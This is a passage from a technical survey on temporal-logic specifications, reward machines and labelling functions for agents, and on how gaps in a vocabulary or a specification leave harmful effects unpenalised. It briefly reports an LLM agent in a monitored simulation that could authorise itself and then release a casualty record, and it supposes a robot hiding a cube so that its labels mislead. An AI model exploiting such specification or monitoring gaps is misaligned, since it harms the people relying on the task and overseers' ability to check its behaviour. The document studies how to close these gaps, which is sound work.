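The theorem concerns properties, so it doesn't imply that every formula containing "next" depends on repeated labels. Wiltsche, in the master's thesis *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications*, needed such formulas because the synthesis method accepted "always", "eventually" and "next" but not "until". One example, with $h$ for "the agent is holding the coffee" and $o$ for "at the office", becomes

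$$\mathsf{G}(h \rightarrow \mathsf{X}(\neg h \rightarrow o)).$$

It means that the agent may stop holding the coffee only on arriving at the office or while it is there. A repeated label can't violate this, since $h$ doesn't change between the copies. On infinite traces an equivalent formula without "next" is

$$\mathsf{G}\big(h \rightarrow (\mathsf{G}\,h \vee (h\,\mathsf{U}\,(\neg h \wedge o)))\big).$$

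(The version in the thesis has just $o$ in place of $\neg h \wedge o$, which is slightly too weak. It allows a trace where $h$ and $o$ are both true at one step and both false at the next.)

The theorem is also limited to LTL. The set of traces with an even number of separate visits to the coffee is stutter-invariant, and a small automaton can recognize it, but no LTL formula defines it, with or without "next". In *On the Complexity of Linear Temporal Logic with Team Semantics*, Lück (2020) proved for one logic about sets of traces that formulas without "next" are stutter-invariant, but left open whether they express every stutter-invariant property.

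Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula is stutter-invariant is PSPACE-complete, a 1996 result of Peled, Wilke and Wolper that Păun and Chechik cite in *Events in Linear-Time Properties*. The problem can be solved using memory polynomial in the length of the formula, but no known algorithm always finishes in polynomial time. Deciding whether some trace satisfies an LTL formula is also PSPACE-complete. A designer who avoids "next" doesn't have to check for stutter invariance.

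### Refinement into smaller steps

Lamport wanted specifications to be stutter-invariant because the size of a step is usually an arbitrary feature of the model. One model of the coffee robot might treat a move to the next cell as a single step, while a more detailed model divides it into twenty motor commands. If the propositions describe only the cell, the detailed model produces the same labels with more repetitions. A correct specification of the task should still hold after this refinement, but $\mathsf{XXX}\,o$ would fail. According to Lück, stutter invariance lets an engineer replace an atomic transition with a complex subroutine. Chechik and Păun, in *Events in Property Patterns*, likewise call invariance essential for keeping levels of abstraction separate.

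Stutter-invariant formulas also allow model checkers such as SPIN, which search a system's possible runs for violations, to examine far fewer states by using a technique called partial-order reduction.

Stutter invariance makes refinement safe, but it also hides events that the specification doesn't name. Suppose one subroutine lifts the cup and checks the lid, and another breaks something on the way. If neither changes a proposition, both only add repeated labels, so a stutter-invariant formula has the same truth value in both cases.

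Sometimes a formula depends on repetition by accident. The "response chain" is a published template for requirements of the form "if $S$ happens and then $T$, $P$ must follow". Chechik and Păun examine its formula:

$$\mathsf{G}\big((S \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{F}\,T) \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{F}(T \wedge \mathsf{F}\,P)\big)$$

Suppose $S$ and $T$ are both true at the first step and never again, and $P$ is never true. No $T$ comes after the first step, so the requirement never applies and the formula is true. If the first label is repeated, the second copy counts as a later $T$ with no $P$ after it, so the formula is false. An unnamed event that takes one step at that point would have the same effect, although it has nothing to do with $S$, $T$ or $P$.

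### Components that take turns

Repeated labels also arise when several programs run side by side. While one component waits, others take steps, and the state visible to the waiting component repeats. Wiltsche notes that this happens naturally when components run on different processors or their clocks drift apart.

A property written for a single component can then change its meaning in the combined system, because "next" now refers to the next step of any component. Bombardelli and Tonetta (2023), in *Asynchronous Composition of LTL Properties over Infinite and Finite Traces*, rewrite each local property so that it skips the steps at which its component is idle. Let *run* be true when the component takes a step. If the component runs infinitely often, their rewriting of "next" amounts to

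$$\mathsf{X}\,\psi \quad\longmapsto\quad \mathsf{X}\big(\neg\mathit{run}\;\mathsf{U}\;(\mathit{run} \wedge \psi')\big),$$

where $\psi'$ is the rewritten form of $\psi$. The formula waits out the idle steps and evaluates $\psi'$ at the next step the component takes. "Until" gets a similar treatment, with idle steps exempt from the condition on its left-hand side.

Outputs don't change while a component is idle, so a formula without "next" about outputs alone needs no rewriting under this assumption. But another component may change the inputs during the idle steps. For example, an input signal might turn on and off again while the component is idle. The formula "the input is eventually on" is then true of the combined trace but false of the steps the component took. Bombardelli and Tonetta therefore rewrite some formulas even though they contain no "next". They also allow for a component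 that stops running altogether, for instance after a crash, so the full rewriting has extra terms for the end of its local trace.

### Events as changes of state

Some requirements are about changes. "The robot drops items only above the table" concerns the moment when the robot lets go. If $h$ means that it is holding an item, letting go means that $h$ is true now and false at the next step, which requires "next". Păun and Chechik call such changes edges:

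$$\uparrow\!A = \neg A \wedge \mathsf{X}A, \qquad \downarrow\!A = A \wedge \mathsf{X}\neg A.$$

The requirement becomes $\mathsf{G}(\downarrow\!h \rightarrow \mathit{above})$, where *above* means the robot is above the table. It is stutter-invariant even though it contains a hidden "next". Two copies of a label have no edge between them, so repeating a label neither creates nor removes a drop.

An edge isn't safe everywhere. The formula $\uparrow\!A$ alone requires $A$ to become true immediately after step 0, and repeating the first label makes it false. Păun and Chechik prove that edges are safe in certain positions. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are stutter-invariant, then so are

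$$\mathsf{F}(\uparrow\!A \wedge \mathsf{X}B \wedge C) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathsf{G}(\uparrow\!A \rightarrow (\mathsf{X}B \vee C)).$$

In the first formula, "eventually" searches the trace for the edge, and $\uparrow\!A$ is false at every step whose label repeats at the next step. Extra copies at the start therefore have no effect. Once the search finds the edge, $\mathsf{X}B$ refers to the step just after the change, and $B$ itself doesn't depend on repetition. Chechik and Păun extend the result to "until", with edges allowed on both sides:

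$$(\neg\!\uparrow\!A \vee \mathsf{X}B \vee C)\;\mathsf{U}\;(\uparrow\!D \wedge \mathsf{X}E \wedge F).$$

(Here $F$ is a sixth stutter-invariant formula, not the operator "eventually".)

These rules don't cover every formula with edges. For example, $\mathsf{F}(\uparrow\!A \wedge \mathsf{X}\!\uparrow\!B)$ requires $B$ to become true exactly one step after $A$ does, and an extra copy of the state between the two changes makes it false. It is also easy to make timing mistakes with edges, because $\downarrow\!h$ is true at the last step before the drop, when the robot still has the item. After a drop, the condition "don't hold anything until the sensor is on" must therefore begin at the next step. Păun and Chechik point out that $\mathsf{G}(\downarrow\!h \rightarrow (\neg h\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathit{sensor}))$ applies the condition one step too early, and correct it by putting "next" in front of the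 "until".

In their earlier formalization of a factory production cell, 10 of 14 properties needed edges. Yet they found almost no explicit use of "next" in a collection of more than 500 temporal formulas, and they attribute this to the false belief that "next" always breaks invariance. The usual substitute was a helper variable that a programmer sets when a change occurs and resets afterwards. In a system with several processes, other processes may take steps before the reset, so the variable stays true too long and can give misleading results.

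A labelling function of the form $L(s, a, s')$ can also name changes directly, with a label such as "the agent has just opened a door". Stutter equivalence is then coarser than a designer might want. If the agent opens two doors on consecutive steps, the two equal labels shrink to one, so a stutter-invariant formula can't distinguish two openings from one, even though the label names that event.

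Edges don't help with events outside the vocabulary. An edge is a change in the truth of a formula over $P$, and an event that leaves every label the same produces no edge.

### Activity that never ends

However long the agent delays in the corridor, $\mathsf{F}\,o$ is true if it eventually reaches the office. If it breaks decorations forever, the trace is $\{\}, \{c\}, \{\}, \{\}, \ldots$ and $\mathsf{F}\,o$ is false. This doesn't contradict stutter invariance, because this trace isn't stutter-equivalent to one in which $o$ occurs. The proof above required every label of the original trace to appear in the same order in the longer one, and here the label $\{o\}$ is missing.

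Krook and colleagues face this case when they merge the states of a large system into a small abstract model. Let $V$ be a set of states that they merge and $T$ a set of states outside it. They use two kinds of "until". The strong kind, $V\,\mathsf{U}\,T$, requires a run in $V$ to enter $T$ eventually. The weak kind, $V\,\mathsf{W}\,T$, also allows the run to stay in $V$ forever. Neither depends on how many steps a finite stay in $V$ takes. An abstract model that didn't distinguish a long stay from an endless one could show a robot arriving at the office when the real robot might circle in the corridor forever.

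Step limits create a finite version of the same problem. Suppose training stops each episode after five labels. The direct run fits within the limit, but the limit cuts off the run with the breakage at $\{\}, \{c\}, \{\}, \{\}, \{\}$, so $\mathsf{F}\,o$ is false. The formula is still stutter-invariant, but the time limit is not, because it turns a delay into a missed delivery.

### Discounting

A simple reward machine respects repetition if, after it reads a label, it stays in its new state and gives a reward of 0 for each immediate repeat of that label. The original coffee machine does this for every label that the office can produce. (The label $\{c, o\}$ would be an exception, because its first occurrence would move the machine from $u_0$ to $u_1$ and its second would produce the reward, but no cell has both marks.) A machine that gives a reward of 1 for every step at cell A doesn't respect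 repetition, and neither does one that subtracts a small amount for every step.

Discounting breaks invariance even for the machines that respect repetition. Let $r_i$ be the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma$ the discount factor. If $k$ extra copies with zero reward follow step $m$, the return changes from $\sum_i \gamma^i r_i$ to

$$\sum_{i \leq m} \gamma^i r_i \;+\; \gamma^k \sum_{i > m} \gamma^i r_i.$$

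Every later reward shrinks by the factor $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the direct coffee run has a return of $0.9^3 = 0.729$, and the run with the breakage has a return of $0.9^5 \approx 0.590$. The run on which the agent merely waited also has a return of 0.590. The return is lower only because of the two extra steps, so breaking a decoration on a route of the original length would not reduce it.

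Some temporal logics have discounting built in. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) study a version of LTL whose formulas have values between 0 and 1. They adopt it because it avoids the limit on learning that Yang and colleagues proved for ordinary LTL. With a discount factor $\lambda < 1$, "eventually $p$" has the value $\lambda^n$ if $p$ first becomes true at step $n$, and "always $p$" has the value $1 - \lambda^n$ if $p$ first fails at step $n$. Inserting $k$ steps before step $n$ therefore lowers the first value to $\lambda^{n+k}$ and raises the second to $1 - \lambda^{n+k}$, so an agent gains by reaching a goal early and by delaying an unavoidable failure.

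In one of their examples, an agent can stay in a state where $p$ is true or leave it permanently for a state where $p$ is false. The objective is "always $p$, and eventually not $p$". This is a contradiction in ordinary LTL, but under discounting its value is the smaller of $\lambda^k$ and $1 - \lambda^k$ when the agent leaves after $k$ steps. For $\lambda = 0.99$, the best policy is to leave after 69 steps, which has a value just under 0.5, while leaving after one step has a value of 0.01. The two traces are stutter-equivalent and differ only in how often the label $\{p\}$ repeats.

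### Clocks and metric time

Designers often do care about duration, and to express it with "next" they have to count steps. Furia and Spoletini give the example of elections held every four years, in a model where each step is one day. Stating that one four-year period begins 1,460 days after another requires 1,460 nested "next" operators.

They show how to remove such chains when changes are rare, meaning that at most a fixed number of steps in any window of a given length are non-redundant. The new formula has no "next", and its size doesn't depend on the distances in the original. It is satisfiable exactly when some trace with such rare changes satisfies the original. A particular trace may still satisfy one formula but not the other, so the method can find contradictions in a specification but can't replace the original for judging a run.

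Other formalisms measure time directly. The basic facts in signal temporal logic are comparisons, such as "the speed is below 2", about quantities that vary over continuous time. Its temporal operators can have time limits. For instance, $\mathsf{F}(c \wedge \mathsf{F}_{[0,3]}\,o)$ requires the agent to reach the office within 3 seconds of being at the coffee. A timed reward machine adds clocks to a reward machine. A clock is a variable that increases as time passes, and a transition can reset it or depend on its value. A timed version of the coffee machine could start a clock at the coffee and give a reward of 1 for the delivery only if the clock reads at most 3 seconds.

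If each step takes 1 second, the direct run reaches the office 2 seconds after the coffee and earns the reward. The run with the breakage and the run with 2 seconds of waiting both take 4 seconds and earn nothing. The duration of the breakage now affects the reward, although the specification still has no name for the event.

Measured time has an advantage over counted steps when a model's level of detail changes. If a more detailed model divides every one-second move into ten shorter steps, each label repeats ten times, but the clock still reads 2 seconds on arrival. The time limit therefore still holds after the refinement that makes $\mathsf{XXX}\,o$ fail.

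### Lost content and lost duration

The labelling function and stutter invariance each discard information, and either can do so without the other. The formulas in the table use the stated vocabulary.

| Difference between two runs | Label traces | Distinguishable without "next"? | Distinguishable with "next"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length; one breaks a decoration, and $P$ lacks $*$ | Identical | No | No |
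| One waits two extra steps in the corridor, and $P$ has a proposition for every cell | Differ in repeated labels | No | Yes |
| One breaks a decoration on a two-step detour from the corridor, and $P$ lacks $*$ | Differ in repeated labels | No | Yes, by length only |
| The same detour, and $P$ includes $*$ | Differ in a label $\{*\}$ | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, projection onto the vocabulary removes what happened but keeps the number of steps. In the second row, the labels identify every position, so projection preserves where the agent was, but a formula without "next" gives the same verdict however long the agent waited. The two problems need separate remedies. Adding $*$ to the vocabulary lets the formula $\mathsf{G}\,\neg *$ forbid the breakage, however many steps it takes. Adding a clock lets the verdict depend on the delay, but a quick breakage still passes.

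## How the labelling function merges different events

Once the vocabulary includes $*$, the formula $\mathsf{G}\,\neg *$ forbids breaking decorations. But it treats a paper flower and an antique vase the same, because stepping on either produces the label $\{*\}$. The labelling function often makes coarser distinctions than a proposition's name suggests.

### Label classes

Two states belong to the same label class if $L$ gives them the same label. If $L$ has the form $L(s, a, s')$, the classes contain transitions instead. Every state or transition belongs to exactly one class, so the classes form a partition, called here the label abstraction of $L$. A vocabulary $P$ allows at most $2^{|P|}$ classes. Two runs of equal length have the same label trace exactly when they are in the same class at every step.

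GeoGrid, one of the test environments in *RM-VLM*, is an 8 × 8 grid with six objects: a circle and a triangle in each of red, green and blue. If the vocabulary contains only "on a circle" and "on a triangle", the 64 cells fall into three classes: 58 empty cells, three circles and three triangles. Adding "on a red object" separates the red circle and the red triangle from the others, which makes five classes. Adding "on a green object" makes seven, one for each object and one for the empty cells. Adding "on a blue object" changes nothing, because the blue circle and the blue triangle are already the only objects of their shape that are neither red nor green.

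Suppose $L'$ adds propositions to the vocabulary $P$ of $L$ but assigns the old ones as before, so that $L'(x) \cap P = L(x)$ for every $x$. If $L'(x) = L'(y)$, deleting the new propositions from both labels gives $L(x) = L(y)$. Each class of $L'$ lies inside a class of $L$, so adding propositions can split classes but never merge them. A new proposition splits a class only if it is true of some members and false of others.

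Different vocabularies can also produce the same partition. When a language model wrote the propositions for GeoGrid, it used one for each of the six objects instead of one for each of the three colours and two shapes. Both vocabularies give the same seven classes, so specifications over either can make the same distinctions.

### How different events get the same label

A labelling function that depends only on the new state ignores the action. In the office gridworld, an agent that walks into a wall stays in its cell. If the agent could also choose to wait, both actions would leave it in the same state. The function would then give both steps the same label, and no formula could forbid walking into walls. A labelling function of the form $L(s, a, s')$ could include a proposition for a move that leaves the agent in place.

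*RM-VLM* defines its labelling function on states, but one of its environments needs something closer to a transition label. In MiniWorld-Pickup, the agent has a first-person view of a room where it collects coloured boxes and balls, and the propositions are events such as "a red object was just picked up". If an image shows no red box, the agent may have picked the box up or turned away from it. The event detector therefore compares two consecutive images, and it runs only at steps where the agent performs the pickup action.

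Sampling can hide events too. OGBench-Scene, a simulated robot environment in the same paper, contains a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube. A model labels every tenth frame of the recorded runs, and interpolation fills in the labels between. Suppose the drawer is closed in frames 20 and 30, but the robot opens it in frame 22 and shuts it in frame 27. The labels are the same as if the drawer had stayed closed. A later sample can reveal a lasting change, such as a broken handle, but not a change that the robot reverses before the next sample.

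Some methods discard further information after labelling. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* presents Prob-IRM, which learns a reward machine from recorded label traces. Before using the traces as examples, it deletes every empty label and then collapses consecutive repeats. This merges more traces than stutter equivalence does. For instance, $\{c\}, \{\}, \{c\}, \{o\}$ becomes $\{c\}, \{o\}$, so two visits to the coffee look like one.

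Any proposition about a quantity needs a threshold. OGBench-Scene has a proposition for a fully open window, and the question given to the labelling model excludes partly open windows. One task is to close the drawer and the window and then lock both. None of the five propositions is about a closed window, so a machine for this task has to use "not fully open" instead of "closed". A window left ajar therefore gets the same label as a shut one. A different threshold would move the boundary, but some range of positions would still share a label.

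A single proposition can also cover several kinds of event. In MiniWorld-Pickup, "a red object was just picked up" is true of both the red box and the red ball. This isn't a problem there because the vocabulary also has propositions for boxes and balls, so colour and shape together identify the object. If the vocabulary had only colours, a machine couldn't enforce the task that includes "never pick up a box". The same problem occurs in logs of language-model agents when one category of tool call covers many different commands.

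Finally, a labelling function may depend on something that usually accompanies the intended fact. The scene description for OGBench-Scene includes the rule that a cube is inside the drawer if it isn't visible. The rule is sensible in a simulator where the cube is always either on the floor or in the drawer. But if the robot could push the cube out of sight behind the drawer, the rule would give that step the same label as putting the cube in the drawer.

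### Coarse labels and wrong labels

If the proposition for the hidden cube means "the cube is inside the drawer", the label is wrong. If it means "the cube isn't visible", the label is correct but covers two different situations. A correct label is coarse when it covers cases that differ in a way that matters. A label is an error when it differs from the one required by the definitions of the propositions. A sensor that fails to react when the agent steps on a decoration makes an error, but a labelling function with no proposition for decorations makes none on that step.

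Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, study monitors that check a running system against a temporal formula. They describe noise as errors introduced into the label trace on its way to the monitor. An error can repeat a label, lose one, swap two neighbours or replace one label with another. These errors apply to traces, not to the events behind them. Two runs with the same label trace therefore have the same set of possible corrupted traces, and the monitor is no better able to tell them apart than it was without noise.

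Labelling errors can also merge cases that correct labels would separate. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022) distinguish the true labelling function from the agent's current estimate of it. In their example, an office floor has two rows of cells, and the agent earns a reward for bringing coffee to the office without meeting an obstacle. The office is in the lower row, but the estimate also labels the cell directly above it as an office ($o$). Suppose the agent reaches that upper cell with the coffee. If it then moves down, it reaches the real office and earns the reward. If it walks into the upper wall and stays put, it earns nothing. Both continuations have the same estimated labels, $\{o\}, \{o\}$. Verginis and colleagues conclude that no reward machine over the same propositions can encode the reward under the estimated labels.

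Better information solves this problem. Their algorithm updates the estimate as sensor readings arrive. They prove that the algorithm eventually finds a correct machine if the episodes are long enough to explore the environment and, from some point on, the estimate matches the true labels with probability above one half. But the proof is about recovering the true labelling function. If that function gives a paper flower and a vase the same label, a perfect estimate does too.

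### Beliefs over machine states

With unreliable labels, an agent can't be sure which state its reward machine should be in. A single false detection of coffee would move the machine to "coffee in hand" and leave it there. Prob-IRM and RM-VLM therefore keep a probability for each machine state, called a belief.

Let $b_t(u)$ be the probability that the machine is in state $u$ before step $t$, and let $P_t(\sigma)$ be the estimated probability that $\sigma$ is the true label of the step. In Prob-IRM, the new belief is

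$$b_{t+1}(u') = \sum_{u}\ \sum_{\sigma\,:\,\delta_u(u,\sigma) = u'} b_t(u)\,P_t(\sigma).$$

The sum covers every pair of old state and label that would take the machine to $u'$. The agent receives the expected reward under these probabilities, and its policy takes the belief as input instead of a definite machine state.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* works through an example with two coffee cells among the 108 cells of the office. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When it reports coffee, Bayes' rule gives the probability of coffee as

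$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65.$$

False alarms are rare, but cells without coffee are so common that about a third of all detections are false. After one detection, the belief is about 0.65 for "coffee in hand" and 0.35 for "no coffee yet". If the agent stays in the cell for two more steps and gets the same reading, the belief in "coffee in hand" rises to 0.88 and then to 0.96. The paper counts this as an overestimate because the formula treats repeated readings of an unchanged cell as independent evidence. It reports that the overestimate has little practical effect.

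The experiments covered three tasks in the office and three in WaterWorld, where the agent has to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. In the main runs, only the sensors for the first required propositions were noisy, and confidence in a detection was set to 100%, 90% or 80%. Each office experiment used five sets of ten random maps. Although Prob-IRM had to learn both the machine and the policy, it generally performed close to an agent with a correct handwritten machine. The exception was the task of visiting A, B, C and D in order at 80% confidence, where one difficult random seed lowered the average. An earlier learning method that assumes correct labels did well in the office without noise and much worse with it. A recurrent neural network, which stores history without a machine, failed all three office tasks at every noise level.

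At 80% confidence, performance was high for sequences of up to three locations, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five, because error-free examples of success become exponentially rarer as the sequence grows. In another test, simple trained classifiers replaced the artificial sensors on the coffee task. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed and false detections, they averaged 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. Neither Prob-IRM nor the agent with the handwritten machine reached optimal performance with these classifiers.

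*RM-VLM* adds knowledge about which labels are possible. Every GeoGrid object has a colour and a shape, so the label "red" without a shape must be a mistake. In a worked example, the task is to reach a red object, and the labelling model detects 90% of true propositions and wrongly outputs 5% of false ones. If it outputs only "red", the belief that the agent hasn't reached a red object stays at 0.94. If it outputs "red" and "circle", the belief that the task is complete rises to 0.84.

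To test this, the researchers flipped correct GeoGrid labels at random. One task was to visit all six objects, red before blue and blue before green. When 2% of the proposition values were wrong, an agent that treated every label as correct succeeded in 55% of episodes, and one that used the full belief succeeded in 79%. When 5% were wrong, the success rates fell to 16% and 52%. The belief depends on an assumed error rate, and assuming 10% when the true rate was 5% reduced success to zero.

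All of these gains come from better guesses about the true label. In both methods, the noise model makes the probability of each reading depend only on the true label. If stepping on a paper flower and stepping on a vase have the same true label, they produce the same distribution of readings, and so the same distribution of beliefs and rewards. As the error rate falls to zero, the belief becomes certain and the reward matches the ordinary machine's, which depends only on the true labels. A real detector might respond differently to the two objects, such as by being less confident about the flower, but these methods would treat the difference as noise.

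### When labels are sufficient for the reward

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* states a condition on the labelling function. The labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and whether the episode has ended. If $h$ is the history of states and actions up to state $s$, and $\lambda$ is its label trace, the reward must satisfy

$$r(h) = r(\lambda, s).$$

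Two histories that end in the same state with the same label trace must therefore get the same reward.

The careful and careless routes in the office both end at (4, 4), and without $*$ they have the same label trace. With the same vocabulary and environment, the condition holds for these two routes if the reward is 1 for any coffee delivery, but fails if the reward is 1 only for a delivery with no breakage.

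The condition tests the labels only against a reward that someone has already chosen, which may be wrong. If the designer forgot about decorations when choosing the reward, a vocabulary without $*$ would pass. In the extreme case, if the reward is always 0, even an empty vocabulary satisfies the reward half of the condition. To learn whether the labels preserve what matters, the designer would need to compare them with the intended reward, including the parts that nobody wrote down.

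The formula includes the current state, so the condition can also hold when a simple reward machine can't use the relevant fact, as in the earlier example where the state has a flag for "decoration broken".

If the condition fails, identical label traces can have different rewards, and the exact method of Xu and colleagues then finds no machine. Prob-IRM tolerates sensor errors by giving every example a finite weight, so it can leave some examples unexplained. This could also hide a gap in the vocabulary, because the learner could fit the more heavily weighted outcome and leave the other unexplained, as if a sensor had failed.

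### Vocabularies written by language models

Someone who writes a vocabulary by hand may include facts that the task description leaves out. For example, the description of the Coffee task in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* doesn't mention decorations, but the task's machine moves to a rejecting state if the agent steps on one, so the vocabulary needs $*$. A language model given only the description could easily leave $*$ out.

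In *RM-VLM*, a language model receives a description of the scene and the text of all the tasks for one environment, and writes a single vocabulary for them. The prompt asks for only the necessary propositions and limits them to events and conditions "that the tasks refer to directly". These can be the completion of an action named in a task, or a state that the agent must reach or avoid. The prompt excludes propositions that count things or describe preconditions or intermediate steps, and it allows only the distinctions between objects that the tasks make.

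An effect that no task mentions, such as knocking over furniture, gets no proposition, even if the scene description mentions furniture. Other propositions might still reveal the effect, but determining whether they do requires a formal test. Sharing one vocabulary across tasks helps a little, because a prohibition in one task, such as never picking up a box, adds a symbol that machines for the other tasks could use.

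The vocabularies that the model wrote had almost no spare symbols. Across all runs, it generated 173 propositions, and all but one appeared in at least one of the machines it later built from them. Its vocabularies could also express every proposition that the tasks required in the experts' reference versions. That is good evidence that the model covers what the tasks mention. It doesn't test for anything else, because the comparison counts only the propositions the tasks require. (The same language model also translated between the two vocabularies for the comparison.)

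The short vocabulary is practical because each additional proposition needs another round of labelling, can introduce more errors and doubles the number of possible labels. Listing everything that might go wrong would require much more labelling, and the list might be endless.

The language model, using its own propositions, produced a machine equivalent to the expert's in 114 of 120 attempts, and the other six were malformed. The experiments on learning policies, however, used expert-written propositions and machines. They show how well a vision model can apply a good vocabulary, but they don't test an agent trained with one that a language model wrote.

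### How accurately a vision model applies the labels

In those experiments, the Gemma-4-31B model labelled recorded images. It answered one question per proposition in GeoGrid and OGBench-Scene, and one per object in MiniWorld-Pickup. The table compares its answers with the simulators' true values. Precision is the share of "true" answers that were correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the model labelled "true".

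| Proposition | True in (% of frames) | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid, all five | 6.3 | 99.6 | 94.5 | 98.9 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup, all five | 1.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| OGBench-Scene: drawer unlocked | 51.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| OGBench-Scene: window unlocked | 54.5 | 97.0 | 98.4 | 96.2 |
| OGBench-Scene: drawer open | 31.9 | 74.6 | 56.3 | 90.1 |
| OGBench-Scene: window fully open | 36.1 | 59.0 | 42.8 | 40.3 |
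| OGBench-Scene: cube inside drawer | 17.0 | 99.3 | 97.8 | 98.4 |

The window was fully open in 36.1% of frames, so answering "no" every time would have been right in 63.9% of them. The model's answers about the window were less accurate than that. The model did far better where the image contained a simple cue. A red handle means that a drawer or window is locked, and the cube is in the drawer whenever it is out of sight. But the 99.3% result for the cube comes from recorded runs in this simulator, so it doesn't measure how often the rule would fail for a robot that had learned to hide the cube somewhere else.

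The robot sometimes learned good policies from poor labels. With the full belief, it opened both the drawer and the window in 98% of test episodes, the same as with true labels. It closed and locked both in 53% of episodes, compared with 97% with true labels. A different learning algorithm reached 92% from the same imperfect labels, so label errors alone don't explain the gap. Simpler ways of tracking the machine state succeeded at closing and locking in only 16% and 13% of episodes, but they also used machines without the extra states that record preconditions such as unlocking.

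The 97% result shows how much correcting the errors can help. With true labels, the robot can reliably tell whether the window is fully open, but a closed window and one left ajar still get the same label.

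## Effects the vocabulary cannot express and effects the specification omits

The two altered coffee machines both fail to penalize a broken decoration, one because no rule uses $*$ and the other because the labels don't record the breakage. These gaps need different repairs, so a designer needs a test that tells them apart.

### The test

Here, an effect is any yes-or-no fact about a raw run, such as "the agent broke a decoration". A raw run is possible if the environment can produce it under some policy.

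By the equal-labels theorem, an effect is inexpressible for a given vocabulary and labelling function if two possible runs have the same label trace and the effect occurs in only one of them.

A specification omits an effect if the label trace determines whether the effect occurred, but changing the effect never changes the verdict. The label trace determines this if, for every trace, the effect occurs in either all or none of the possible runs with that trace. If the effect has its own proposition $q$, the specification omits it when every pair of possible runs whose labels differ only in $q$ has the same verdict. If any such pair has different verdicts, the specification constrains the effect.

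The careful and careless routes to the office provide the pairs for all three versions of the coffee machine.

| | $*$ in $P$ and used | $*$ in $P$ but ignored | $*$ missing from $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of the careful run | $\{\}, \{c\}, \{\}, \{\}, \{o\}$ | $\{\}, \{c\}, \{\}, \{\}, \{o\}$ | $\{\}, \{c\}, \{\}, \{\}, \{o\}$ |
| Labels of the careless run | $\{\}, \{c\}, \{*\}, \{\}, \{o\}$ | $\{\}, \{c\}, \{*\}, \{\}, \{o\}$ | $\{\}, \{c\}, \{\}, \{\}, \{o\}$ |
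| Rewards (careful, careless) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Do the labels settle the breakage? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can a change in $*$ alone change the reward? | Yes | No | There is no $*$ to change |
| The breakage is | constrained | omitted | inexpressible |
| Repair | None | A new rule | A new proposition with a way to detect it, then a new rule |

One pair of runs with the same labels proves that an effect is inexpressible if the effect occurs in only one of them. Proving that the labels determine whether the effect occurred requires ruling out every such pair, which a program can do by exhaustive search in a small model. For example, if the environment's state consists of the agent's position and a flag for "decoration broken", the program runs two copies of the environment side by side and moves them only by pairs of transitions that have the same label. The breakage is inexpressible if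 the program reaches a pair of states with the flag set in just one copy; otherwise, the labels determine whether the decoration broke. An office with 108 cells has 216 states including the flag, so there are at most $216^2 = 46{,}656$ pairs to search.

A specification can prevent an inexpressible effect only by rejecting every label trace on which the effect might occur. In the third version of the machine, this would mean rejecting $\{\}, \{c\}, \{\}, \{\}, \{o\}$, which is also the trace of the careful delivery.

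### Repairing each gap

The designer can repair the omission by adding one condition, either $\mathsf{G}\,\neg *$ in the formula or a rule that sends every label containing $*$ to the terminal state $x$. The sensors and the labelling function stay the same, so the designer can apply the new condition to label traces already recorded. The four office tasks that Toro Icarte and colleagues used in 2020 all have such a condition, since each description ends with "without breaking any decoration".

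If $*$ is missing, the designer first has to add the proposition and ground it, which means providing code, a sensor or a log that determines when it is true. The breakage then counts as an omitted effect until a rule uses $*$. Old label traces don't help, because they don't show which deliveries were careless. Old raw runs might help if they include the agent's positions and someone knows where the decorations stood.

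Both kinds of gap can exist in one system. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for simulated agents that plan medical evacuations by calling software tools. One rule allowed an agent to release a casualty's record to a partner only if an earlier event had granted authority for it. The agent could call the tool that grants authority, so it could authorize itself and then release the record. Every event already included a field for who had acted, but the rule didn't use it. The repair added a condition that authority counts only if it comes from someone other than the agent.

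Kekatos and colleagues also say that their guarantee doesn't cover changes in the world that the monitoring software can't observe. If a change leaves no trace in the event stream, no new condition on the stream can detect it until something records the change.

### Propositions that matter only sometimes

A specification can constrain a proposition in some machine states but not in others. In the original coffee machine, $o$ matters only in $u_1$ and $c$ only in $u_0$. A designer therefore has to apply the omission test in each state separately.

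The original machine constrains $*$ in both working states, but it stops in $t$ after the delivery. If the environment kept running, breaking a decoration on the way back would carry no penalty. The formula $\mathsf{G}\,\neg *$ covers this case because it applies to every step of the trace.

Designers often create such contexts deliberately. In Kekatos and colleagues' system, one rule prohibits aircraft flying under a protective medical marking from carrying military supplies across the forward line. Flying with the marking, carrying the supplies and crossing the line are each lawful alone, so the rule has a guard, a condition that must be true before the rule applies. Here, the guard is that the aircraft has crossed the line, and until then its cargo makes no difference to the rule.

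Kekatos and colleagues show that adding a guard can remove refusals but can't create any. By the same reasoning, a guard can only add to the situations in which an effect is unconstrained. If a designer adds a guard to stop false alarms and makes it too narrow, the specification has an omission even though it seems to cover the effect.

A proposition can also occur in a formula and never matter at all. Suppose a designer wants the agent to reach the office, preferably without breaking anything first, and writes

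$$(\neg *\,\mathsf{U}\,o)\ \vee\ \mathsf{F}\,o.$$

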